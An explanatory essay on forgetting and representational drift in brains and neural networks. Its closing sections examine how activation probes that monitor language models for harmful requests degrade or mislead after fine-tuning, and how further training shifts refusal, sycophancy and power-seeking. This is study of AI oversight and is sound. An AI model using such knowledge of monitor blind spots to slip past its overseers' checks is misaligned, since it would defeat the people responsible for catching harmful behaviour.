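Sparse codes reduce overlap by letting only a few units respond to each input. If two inputs each activate a random 500 of 1,000 units, they share about 250. If each activates 100, they share about 10, or a tenth of their active units instead of half. But real inputs don't activate units at random, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs Zhang and colleagues found that the groups of units serving different tasks still overlapped by at least 90 per cent in their sparse network. Sparsity can also reduce accuracy, which fell by about three points when they imposed it on a backpropagation network that received preprocessed versions of these photographs. They also tried a fixed extra layer that cut the overlap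 between tasks at the input from 0.79 to 0.18, but every later measure of performance got worse.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which pairs a fast memory with a slow one. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, and the neocortex gradually integrates them with older ones. *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks* (2018) notes that connections in the hippocampus appear to be less stable, which would suit a temporary store. The wake and sleep phases that Google researchers described in October 2026 divide the work similarly. Such a system still needs a way to select which memories to transfer, and the transfer is itself training, which can interfere with what the slow memory already contains.

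### Whether local rules forget less

*Controlled Forgetting* (2019) identifies reliance on a global error as one of the largest causes of forgetting under backpropagation. It argues that if a rule depends on local activity, different parts of the network can handle different tasks. Locality does not guarantee this, as the delta rule shows. But in a network with hidden layers, local rules can distribute changes differently from backpropagation, and some distributions may cause less forgetting.

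*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a bear at a river. When the bear sees the river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should learn to expect the sound less while still expecting the smell as much as before.

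A small version of the network has one middle unit that feeds both predictions. If the input and all three weights are 1, both predictions are 1, while the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the middle unit because that unit contributed to the error in the sound prediction. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sound prediction falls to 0.81, but the smell prediction, which was correct, also falls, to 0.90.

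In predictive coding, the middle unit's activity first settles at 0.67. This would make the smell prediction too low, so an error appears at the smell output and the weight to that output increases. After the update, the sound prediction is 0.92 and the smell prediction is 0.99. The correction to the sound prediction is smaller than with backpropagation, but it disturbs the smell prediction much less for its size. Song and colleagues measure this with target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change the network needed and the change it made. In this example, backpropagation scores 0.88 and predictive coding 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

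The researchers call this order of events prospective configuration. They found higher alignment in larger, randomly generated networks too, and error fell faster in a 15-layer image classifier. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, which makes the comparison fairer. They also report better results than backpropagation when networks learn several tasks in turn. In a network with no hidden layers, the alignment is 1 and the advantage disappears, as the delta rule would suggest.

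This is probably the best evidence that a local rule can itself reduce interference. However, target alignment measures the side effects of learning from one experience, and a deployed system would go through a very large number of updates. The advantage also shrinks as the settled activities approach their forward values, where predictive coding and backpropagation converge. The paper lists affiliations with universities and two companies, Fractile and VERSES.

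The evidence from replay is harder to interpret. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, Nalagatla and Grandhe (2025) compared two ways of generating old examples while a classifier learned new tasks. Average accuracy on Split-MNIST was 94.2 per cent with a predictive coding generator and 89.1 per cent with a backpropagation generator. On a 100-class version of CIFAR, accuracy was 65.3 per cent with predictive coding and 52.1 per cent with backpropagation, and forgetting was 12.4 and 24.9 per cent. But the local rule was used to train the generator, and the paper describes the same type of classifier for both versions. The two generators also had different designs, so one may simply have produced better examples. Another reason for caution is that the paper reports an average reduction in forgetting of 15.3 per cent, but its table implies reductions of 50 to 64 per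 cent.

Two papers from July 2026 report a much larger difference. Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, propose that forgetting is inherent in how backpropagation assigns credit. They tested CMP (Cognitive Memory Primitive), a network of about 6.5 million parameters that predicts text one byte at a time. It uses sparse codes, keeps a fast and a slow memory, and learns without passing errors back through its layers. They trained it on different kinds of text in turn, such as Wikipedia articles, program code and Shakespeare, without replaying earlier text.

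The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better, so positive backward transfer means forgetting. Backward transfer was 0.148 for CMP and 2.790 for an unprotected Transformer (the design behind most language models) of the same size. With online EWC, which keeps one running estimate of each weight's importance, the Transformer's backward transfer was 2.246.

CMP was also far less accurate than the Transformer. Backward transfer compares a model with its own earlier performance, so a model that learned less had less to forget. The paper gives no error bars for this comparison, and one of its charts labels the comparison as covering five kinds of text, not the fifteen in the main experiment. In a separate test with less data, CMP's forgetting ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 depending on the order of the texts.

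CMP also contains a brake on learning. For each group of weights, the program adds up the average distance the weights moved during earlier texts and divides later updates by 1 + 5*I*, where *I* is that total. When *I* is 0.2, the next update is half its normal size. Atmuri and colleagues say they added the brake because a plain delta rule is "itself a route back to forgetting". Some of the difference from the Transformer may therefore come from the brake, the memories or the sparse codes. On Split-MNIST, the version with the brake did no better than one without it, but neither forgot by the paper's measure, so the brake had no forgetting to reduce.

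A second paper with the same title, by Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), reports the same results but makes a weaker claim. It does not aim to show that backpropagation alone is responsible for forgetting. Both papers come from Arkadhi, a company whose founder is the lead author, and the code is not public.

The experiments of Zhang and colleagues separate these ingredients better. Their network has a local rule and sparse activity, but without stored images it reached only 19.4 per cent on Split-MNIST, about the same as the unprotected backpropagation network of de Haan and colleagues. It reached 95.1 per cent when it saw all the digits in random order, so the rule could learn the digits but could not retain them through a sequence. With replay and resting units, the network reached the 91.6 per cent described earlier, and a sparse backpropagation network on the same schedule reached 92.2 per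 cent. Removing the stored images therefore lowered the local network's accuracy by 72 points, while replacing its rule with backpropagation changed the result by less than one point.

The researchers found something similar with the preprocessed photographs. The local network scored 42.3 per cent and a backpropagation network with equally sparse activity scored 40.4, but one without the sparsity scored 43.7. They conclude that the differences come from how many units are active, and that the learning rule explains none of the remaining gap. These are small image tasks, and a different local rule might do better.

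Forgetting can also vary a lot under the same learning rule. In *Improving Performance in Continual Learning Tasks using Bio-Inspired Architectures* (2023), a brain-inspired network's weights for earlier classes dropped after each task, but more gradually when the researchers had tuned the network's settings on a sequence of tasks instead of a single task.

*Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (Barari, Kim and MacLellan, 2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. Its system, Cobweb/4V, sorts images into a tree of concepts and stores running statistics for each one. When a digit appeared only in the first two of ten batches of training data, ordinary networks' accuracy on it fell towards zero, while Cobweb/4V's declined only gradually. Barari and colleagues credit both the system's selective updates and its use of statistics. One new example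 barely changes an average over a thousand old ones, so this kind of rule gives old data lasting weight. But the tree also adds concepts as it learns, which gives it memory that a fixed-size network lacks.

### When a network stops learning

Protecting a network's old skills does not preserve its ability to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks, one after another, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy on new ones meant that the network was learning less well. Networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they performed close to or below the level of a simple linear network.

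In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 classes, five at a time. The researchers kept training it on the old classes so that forgetting would not distort the result. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

Loss of plasticity can occur even if the task never changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk using proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. The ant improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing. The researchers could not run a systematic study of large language models because each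 training run would cost millions of dollars, so it remains unclear how far these results apply to such models. If they do, a developer who discovers a fault after long use may find that corrective training works less well than it would have before release.

Some common training tools, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse. L2 regularisation, which pulls all weights towards zero, often helped, but it left the ant's weights so small that the ant could not settle on good behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with their local network, which also shrinks its weights at every step. With 100 classes, each class supplied too few examples to offset the shrinkage, so activity in the deeper layers fell to a fifth of its former level and accuracy dropped close to chance. This failure came from a poorly matched setting rather than long training, but it shows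 that a local rule can also leave a network unable to learn.

Remedies for forgetting can themselves reduce plasticity. The brake in CMP can only tighten, because the total movement of the weights never falls, so each new text has less effect than it would have had earlier. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, instead maintains plasticity by resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. It kept networks learning across thousands of tasks. However, a rarely active unit may still support a rarely needed skill, such as refusing an unusual and dangerous request, so resetting it could restore plasticity but damage that skill.

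## Representational drift in the brain

Training that changes an artificial network's weights often damages what the network learned earlier. Animals keep many skills for months or years, although the connections in their brains constantly change. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, note that the hippocampus probably replaces all its dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals, within several weeks. Neuroscientists have also observed what they call representational drift, in which the activity of many neurons changes over days and weeks while the animal's behavior stays the same.

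### What counts as drift

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines drift as a change in the neural representation of a task without a change in performance on that task. A task here is a group of inputs that an animal has to make decisions about, such as odours to tell apart. If performance improves or deteriorates, the change counts as learning or forgetting. The changes must also accumulate. A neuron's response to the same odour varies with the animal's attention and with chance events at the neuron's connections, but this noise doesn't count as drift because it averages out around a fixed response.

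| | Representation of the task | Performance on the task | Does the change accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changes | Improves | Yes |
| Forgetting | Changes | Deteriorates | Yes |
| Representational drift | Changes | Stays the same | Yes |
| Reverting noise | Varies around a fixed pattern | Stays the same | No |

Experimenters separate drift from noise by recording on many days. If the responses on days 8 and 32 resemble the response on day 0 equally closely, the differences are probably noise. If the resemblance keeps falling as the interval grows, the changes are accumulating.

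Representational drift is defined as a change in neural representations while performance stays constant, so studies of drift include only cases in which behaviour stayed stable. Researchers would have reported the other cases as forgetting. These studies can show that behaviour can remain stable while representations change, but not how often it does.

### Recordings from the mouse brain

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which become active when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In a study published in 2013, a team at Stanford University fitted mice with microscopes weighing less than 2 grams and filmed a protein that glows when a neuron fires a burst of spikes. Four mice ran back and forth along a familiar 84-centimetre track in ten sessions over 45 days, and the team identified between 515 and 1,040 neurons in each mouse.

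About 31 per cent of these neurons were active in any one session, and only 2.8 per cent were active in all ten. Sessions five days apart shared about 25 per cent of their place cells, and sessions 30 days apart shared about 15 per cent. But if a neuron was a place cell in two sessions, it nearly always marked the same place. The team used these returning cells to train a decoder, a program that estimates the mouse's position from neural activity. Even on data from 30 days later, the decoder's median error was no more than about 13 centimetres.

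The posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what a mouse sees into a decision about where to go, changes more thoroughly. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start told the mouse whether to turn left or right for a reward. The mice performed the task almost perfectly for about a month while the researchers recorded from the same neurons. Only about 7 per cent of the neurons kept a consistent relationship to the maze and the mouse's movements over gaps of 10 to 20 days.

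Most of the other neurons gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial. Few switched to the opposite preference, so a decoder with fixed weights could still tell the two kinds of trial apart better than chance after more than a week. The mice also appeared to need this region for the task. Briefly silencing it in a separate group reduced correct choices from about 85 per cent to just above chance, although the silencing may have affected neighbouring regions too.

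In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) found that responses to odours in the piriform cortex, a large region that processes smells, changed almost completely over 32 days. They cemented electrodes in place in six mice and followed 379 units, each probably a single neuron. Every eight days, the mice smelled a set of four or eight odours. Within a single day, one set of responses accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in another. This fell to 52 per cent across eight days and 8 per cent across 32 days. A decoder trained on the first day's responses performed close to chance by the last day.

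The researchers also treated each day's response to an odour as a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and measured the angle between the lists. The angle is 0° for identical patterns and 90° for unrelated ones. It grew by 1.0 to 1.3° per day, depending on how it was estimated. About the same share of neurons responded to each odour throughout, and a new decoder trained on any given day could still tell that day's odours apart, though slightly less well towards the end.

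### Where representations stay stable

Other neurons hardly drift at all. According to The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain*, monkey neurons that respond to faces kept the same responses for up to a year, and cells in the motor cortex of rats remained stable over long periods. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over six months in the bulb, which sends smell signals to the piriform cortex. Most of the drift in the piriform cortex therefore probably does not come from the bulb.

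Van der Veldt and colleagues find that, across many studies, drift tends to be slowest in regions close to the senses or the muscles and fastest in the hippocampus, which is many connections away from both. They suggest that each region adds its own changes to the ones it receives from others. But few studies have compared several regions directly, and their own comparison combines different animals and tasks.

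The same region can also drift in one situation and stay stable in another. The place cells of bats that fly fixed routes are far more stable than those of mice, possibly because the bats repeat their behaviour so closely. A zebra finch sings one song all its life, and the neurons that time the song drift during practice and after sleep but very little during performance. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) notes that in the mouse visual cortex, responses to simple moving stripes stayed stable for weeks, while responses to films of natural scenes changed considerably.

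### How behaviour can stay the same

A readout is whatever turns a representation into an output, such as the downstream neurons that control a movement. To illustrate how a readout can tolerate drift, Rule and colleagues use one that adds the activities of two neurons, *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>. If an odour produces the activities (3, 1) at first and (1, 3) a month later, the output is 4 both times. The angle between the two patterns is 53°, and an experimenter who recorded only the first neuron would see its activity fall by two thirds, but the animal's behaviour would not change.

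The readout responds only to the sum, so changing the difference, *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>, while the sum stays fixed has no effect on it. Such directions make up the readout's null space. With two neurons, one of the two independent directions is null. With 100 neurons and one output, 99 out of 100 are. If the pattern across 100 neurons takes a step of length 1 in a random direction, it typically moves only 1/√100 = 0.1 along the direction that the readout uses. This redundancy would explain why Driscoll and colleagues' fixed decoder lasted for over a week.

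It would also explain why the decoder got worse. The net movement from random steps grows with the square root of their number, so after 100 steps the movement along the readout's direction is typically 0.1 × √100 = 1, the length of one full step. Rule and colleagues expect drift to disrupt behaviour eventually unless something corrects it.

Some researchers look for stability in the geometry of the representations, meaning how similar the patterns for different inputs are to one another. Suppose the first odour produces the pattern (3, 1) in two neurons and a second odour produces (0, 1). The distance between the patterns is 3. If the neurons exchange roles, the patterns become (1, 3) and (1, 0), and the distance is still 3. A readout that adds the two activities still gives 4 for the first odour and 1 for the second. But a readout that uses only the first neuron could tell the odours apart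 before the exchange, when that neuron's activity was 3 or 0, but not afterwards, when it is 1 for both. Stable geometry preserves the information, but some readouts would have to adjust to use it.

Researchers disagree about how stable the geometry is. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* finds that hippocampal activity still represents the animal's environment even though most cells change. The review *Statistical learning and representational drift* (2025) proposes that the brain actively maintains the similarities between patterns by continuing to learn the statistics of its surroundings. But in the piriform cortex, Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities themselves changed over time, until they were almost as different as if the researchers had shuffled the odours' labels. Schaffer (2023) argues the opposite in *Stable geometry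 is inevitable in drifting neural representations*. The choice of odours may matter, because Schoonover and colleagues deliberately used very dissimilar ones.

If neither redundancy nor geometry is enough, the readout can keep learning. Suppose the odour's pattern drifts from (3, 1) to (1, 2), so the sum falls from 4 to 3. If the readout starts with weights of 1 and 1 and follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, its weights become 1.2 and 1.4, and the output is 1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 4 again. This correction requires a signal that the right answer is 4. The mice in the virtual maze had such a signal, because they received a reward after each correct turn. Rule and colleagues suggest that brain regions could also correct one another. If one region predicts the activity of another, as in predictive coding, drift in either would produce an error that both could use to adjust. They present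 this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

Rule and O'Leary later showed in a model how a readout could keep up with drift without any outside error signal. Their "self-healing" code combines Hebbian learning with a process that keeps each neuron's overall activity in its normal range. For example, a readout neuron might fire for one odour because ten input neurons drive it. Each day, one of the original ten stops responding to the odour and a new neuron starts. The other nine inputs still make the readout fire at the same time as the new neuron, so the Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between the two. After ten days, none of the original inputs remain, but the readout still fires for the odour.

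This only works if the animal smells the odour often enough. If the odour is absent for ten days while the inputs go on changing, the readout will no longer match any of them when the odour returns. Driscoll and colleagues similarly expect that an animal could lose an association it does not practise, while frequent practice would keep the readout up to date. A skill used once a year may therefore be harder to protect from drift than one used every day.

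### Why representations drift

One possible cause of drift is synaptic turnover, in which connections between neurons form and disappear even when the animal is not learning. On its own, turnover would gradually return learned connections to their untrained state, so van der Veldt and colleagues think it contributes to drift but is not the only cause. They point to evidence that drift slows with age, as turnover and plasticity do.

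Drift could also come from ongoing learning. In the two-neuron example, suppose noise moves the pattern from (3, 1) to (2.8, 1.4), so the sum rises to 4.2. Learning corrects the error by lowering both activities by 0.1, which gives (2.7, 1.3) and a sum of 4. The difference between the neurons has fallen from 2 to 1.4, and nothing restores it because the change causes no error. Over many repetitions, the pattern wanders along the null direction while the output stays close to 4. The Transmitter describes a model by Farhad Pashakhanloo and colleagues in which randomness in the environment pushes neurons to drift together in this way.

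Schoonover and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which the brain changes old representations as it stores new memories. They compare the piriform cortex to a scratch pad that quickly records recent smells and then overwrites them. A mouse keeps smelling its cage and food between tests, and learning about those odours could alter the patterns for the test odours. A region that learns more slowly might keep the long-term record, as in the theory of complementary learning systems. In the hippocampus, the changes might even be useful. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* links them to a record of when events happened, since different cells are active in the same place on different days.

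*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* explains how to test these accounts against each other. Representations should wander at random if turnover alone causes drift, but should move in directions that reflect the animal's experience if experience causes it. The paper finds that experience influences drift in the mouse visual cortex.

Experience affects drift differently in different brain regions, however. In the piriform cortex, responses to odours that mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4° per day, compared with 0.9° for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted by 1.0° per day, about as fast as responses to the unfamiliar ones. In the hippocampus, returning mice to the same environment more often speeds up drift, according to research cited by van der Veldt and colleagues.

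It is also unclear how learning something new affects drift. When Driscoll and colleagues taught two of their mice additional cues, activity changed more within each session, but the rate of change across days stayed about the same. The neurons that came to represent the new cues were often ones that had recently represented the old cues, and the mice still performed well on both. In another experiment that van der Veldt and colleagues describe, exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of an older representation. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that new memories are the main cause of drift, at least in the hippocampus. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* describes the mechanism of drift in the piriform cortex as still unknown.

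### The dispute over whether drift is real

When several teams reported drift nearly two decades ago, many neuroscientists dismissed it as experimental error. An electrode that slips by a few hundredths of a millimetre can start recording a different neuron, and the data will look as though the original neuron had changed its response. The recording method also seems to matter. *Persistence of neuronal representations through time and damage* notes that electrodes tend to show place cells keeping their locations for days or weeks, while imaging often shows drastic changes. The protein in the Stanford experiments gives only a weak signal when a neuron fires a single spike, so some cells that seemed to drop out may only have become less active. The Stanford team considered this possible but unlikely.

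Schoonover and colleagues checked whether their electrodes had slipped. The shape of each unit's electrical signal on day 32 had a median correlation of 0.97 with its shape on day 0, compared with 0.31 between different units on the same day. The units' estimated positions moved by a median of 3.5 thousandths of a millimetre, less than half the distance to the most similar neighbouring unit. The best evidence against slipping is the difference in drift between familiar and unfamiliar odours. The researchers recorded responses to both from the same units in the same sessions, so losing track of neurons should have affected both equally.

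The Transmitter reports on a poll of about 100 neuroscientists at a four-day meeting about drift at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Before the talks began, five of them voted for the claim that drift was mostly a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics, and by the end nobody did. People who attend a meeting about drift are probably more likely than others to believe in it, so the poll is weak evidence about neuroscientists in general. But it suggests that the remaining disagreement among specialists is about what drift is and what causes it.

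David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health told The Transmitter that researchers use the term "representational drift" for fundamentally different systems and processes, and so talk past one another. He also questions why anyone would expect neurons to respond in the same way forever, since the brain's job is to adapt. If every change in a neuron's responses counts as drift, the term explains very little.

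Van der Veldt and colleagues' definition answers part of this objection by requiring that changes accumulate and performance stay constant. But it assumes that the animal receives identical inputs and behaves identically on both occasions, which rarely happens. Driscoll and colleagues addressed this by modelling how each neuron's activity depended on the mouse's running, its position and what it saw. They found that differences in behaviour explained only a small part of the change. The mice in the main piriform experiment had no task, so it could not test whether performance stayed constant. Whether the piriform result meets the strict definition therefore depends on a smaller experiment in which the mice had something to learn.

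### A learned fear and a drifting odour

Almost all the recordings come from animals that were perceiving something, navigating or making a practised movement. Schoonover and colleagues' smaller experiment comes closest to testing what an animal seeks or avoids. In a single session, they gave five mice eight mild electric shocks, each paired with the same odour, and presented another odour without a shock. From the next day until the recordings ended, the mice retreated into a virtual burrow when they smelled the odour paired with the shock, but not when they smelled others.

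The representation of the feared odour drifted by 1.2° per day, compared with 0.9° for the odour presented without a shock and 1.0° for neutral odours. These differences were not statistically significant, so the feared odour's importance to the mice did not noticeably stabilise its representation in the piriform cortex. The mice continued to fear the odour despite the drift.

However, the fear may not have depended on the drifting neurons. Schoonover and colleagues note that the olfactory bulb, where responses are stable, also sends signals directly to regions that link smells with good or bad outcomes, including part of the amygdala. Driscoll and colleagues silenced the parietal cortex in their experiment, but Schoonover and colleagues did not silence the piriform cortex to test whether the mice would still avoid the odour. The mice may therefore have kept their fear either by adjusting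 to the drift or by using a pathway that hardly drifted. The experiment also tested only one response to one threat, so it cannot show whether an animal's preferences among different outcomes would stay the same over months of drift.

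## Drift in artificial networks and the reliability of internal monitors

Neuroscientists can record a few hundred of a mouse's neurons, and they rarely know what else the animal learned between sessions. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, choose every training example and save a checkpoint at any time. They can therefore test whether the network keeps its skills while its representations drift, and whether a monitor trained on the old representations still works on the new ones.

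### Drift while a network learns new tasks

Van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that artificial networks would show drift only under learning methods that do not explicitly prevent their weights from changing. Si and Qin (2026) tested this prediction in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 100 classes of photographs, split into 20 successive tasks of five classes each. After each task, they showed the network the same images from the first task and recorded its activity.

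They compared checkpoints by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activity patterns. Patterns that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 53° apart and have a similarity of 0.6.

With replay, the network stayed accurate on old tasks and learned new ones, while its representations of the original images became steadily less similar to the early ones. Later layers changed faster than earlier layers. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, kept the representations almost unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly. A method called learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs but not in its weights, produced an intermediate amount of drift.

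Si and Qin found the same pattern in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, so its activity unfolds over time. It learned 18 short tasks, such as responding to a stimulus after a delay or deciding whether two stimuli match. With replay, almost every accuracy score was at least 0.95, however many tasks had come in between. But the correlation between the network's activity over a whole trial at two checkpoints fell to 0.59 when the checkpoints were furthest apart. The timing of individual units' activity changed most, with a correlation of 0.43, and their average activity changed least, with a correlation of 0.63.

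The geometry of the representations was more stable than the patterns themselves. Si and Qin compared the geometry at different checkpoints using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 if the similarities between images are the same at both. In the last three of the image network's four stages, CKA was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the drift therefore resembled a rotation of the whole set of patterns.

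In another experiment, Si and Qin kept replay and added a penalty for changing the first task's representations. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. A developer who keeps representations still so that old monitors go on working might therefore have to accept slower or poorer learning. Si and Qin caution that the penalty may restrict learning for reasons unrelated to drift, and that another form of anchoring might impair learning less.

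The comparison of methods is qualitative, because the methods differed in how well they retained old tasks and learned new ones. The networks were also given the task each test image came from, which makes retention easier. All of them learned through gradients and backpropagation, so the experiments don't show what would happen with local learning rules.

### Drift when there is nothing left to learn

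Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, provides some evidence about local learning rules. He studied networks that had already learned their task and kept learning on inputs from the same source. The networks had learned to ignore the part of each input that was irrelevant to the task, but that part still caused their representations to drift.

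A single unit following Oja's rule shows how drift can start. Suppose its weights are (1, 0), so it responds only to its first input. If the input is (1, 0.2), the unit's activity is 1, and the rule changes the weights by *η*(0, 0.2). If only one input is active, the weights don't change. In a single unit, later inputs tend to correct this disturbance, but in a network with several output units, repeated disturbances slowly move the weights among equally good solutions.

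For a simple case, Pashakhanloo derives the approximate rate of drift:

*D* ≈ *η*<sup>3</sup>*λ*<sup>2</sup>(*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) / 8

Here *n* is the number of input dimensions, *m* is the number of output units, and *λ* is the variance of each ignored dimension, which is small compared with the variance of 1 in each relevant dimension. Doubling *λ* makes drift four times as fast, and halving the learning rate *η* makes it one-eighth as fast. With only one output unit, the formula gives no drift because a one-dimensional representation cannot rotate.

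The formula applies to a multi-unit version of Oja's rule and to Similarity Matching, whose updates are fully local. Networks trained by gradient descent also drifted faster when the ignored inputs varied more. The theory covers only linear networks and small learning rates, although a simulated nonlinear network behaved similarly. If the result extends to larger systems, an assistant that had stopped improving could still drift in ordinary use, because most of what users send is irrelevant to any particular skill.

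### Two ways a monitor can fail

Many internal monitors are probes, which are simple classifiers, usually linear, trained to detect something such as a harmful request from a model's internal activity. A probe stays fixed after it is trained. When the representations in an earlier layer change, further training can adjust the model's later layers to match, but it does not update the probe.

Suppose an assistant refuses a request if the combined signal from two neurons is above 3, and a probe flags the request as harmful if the first neuron's activity is above 2. Before release, a request for malware produces activity of (3, 1) in the two neurons. The table shows what could happen after further learning.

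| | Activity | Signal that controls refusal | Does the assistant refuse? | Does the probe flag the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | (3, 1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The neurons exchange roles | (1, 3) | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes | No |
| Activity falls | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 | No | Yes |
| The readout's first weight halves | (3, 1) | 0.5 × 3 + 1 = 2.5 | No | Yes |

When the neurons exchange roles, the probe misses the harmful request even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. In the last two rows, the behaviour has changed, but the probe still correctly identifies the request as harmful. Anyone who took that result as evidence that the assistant would refuse would be wrong.

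*RefusalGuard* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where further training may move harmful requests away from the region of activity that produces refusal or may rotate that region itself. Other evidence suggests that a readout can change while much of the representation stays in place. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes to detect the authorship of a text in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes transferred between the two versions with little loss while the model was processing the text, but only partly at the position where it forms its answer.

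### Behaviour and internal concepts in the same models

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tracked behaviour and internal activity together. They used mathematics or programming to further train four language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that had already received safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate reference solutions. A second version of this training added a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, a program checked the models' own solutions and rewarded correct ones.

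The researchers then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. Using a margin of five points, the researchers classed 18 of 60 results as shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 3 after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, results improved about as often as they worsened. In two of the models, the strongest KL penalty cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points but also reduced some improvements.

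Elcock and colleagues also measured, for seven concepts, the distance between a model's average activity on opposite examples, such as power-seeking and neutral answers. For example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (0, 1), the distance is 3. If training moves the first average to (2.4, 1), the distance falls to 2.4, which is 0.8 times its original value. Supervised fine-tuning reduced several of these distances, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved them. Changes in distance correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts, from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

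These correlations suggest that internal measurements could help detect changes in behaviour, but they would be difficult to turn into an alarm. The correlation was positive for refusal and negative for power-seeking and sycophancy, so a shrinking distance means different things for different concepts. During supervised fine-tuning, some behaviours, including sycophancy, got worse and then partly recovered, while the representations kept moving away from the original model. An alarm based on that movement would have indicated a worsening problem while those behaviours were improving.

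The study also didn't test a fixed monitor. Elcock and colleagues used labelled examples to recalculate the averages after training, so their measurements followed the concepts as they moved. They trained each combination of model, method and task only once, which leaves some doubt about how much the results would vary between runs.

### Whether probes survive further training

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models and applied the same probes, unchanged, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

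Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, lowered it by that much in 43 per cent of cases, and a version of LoRA that starts from a quantised model did so in 54 per cent. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70, which he considers unusable.

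Small changes in AUC can hide larger losses in detection. The median AUC of the harmful-request probes fell by 0.024 across all updates. But with the threshold set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Tsatsos (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy.

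A probe can tolerate some rotation because movement in its null space does not affect its score. In a simple model, a 30-degree rotation would leave the probe with cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the separation between the two classes. On the reasoning models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that newly trained probes achieved.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. Duan used the same set for his refusal probes, which were his most stable, with large drops in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for probes that detect private information. Tsatsos also chose the layers where the two classes were easiest to separate, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

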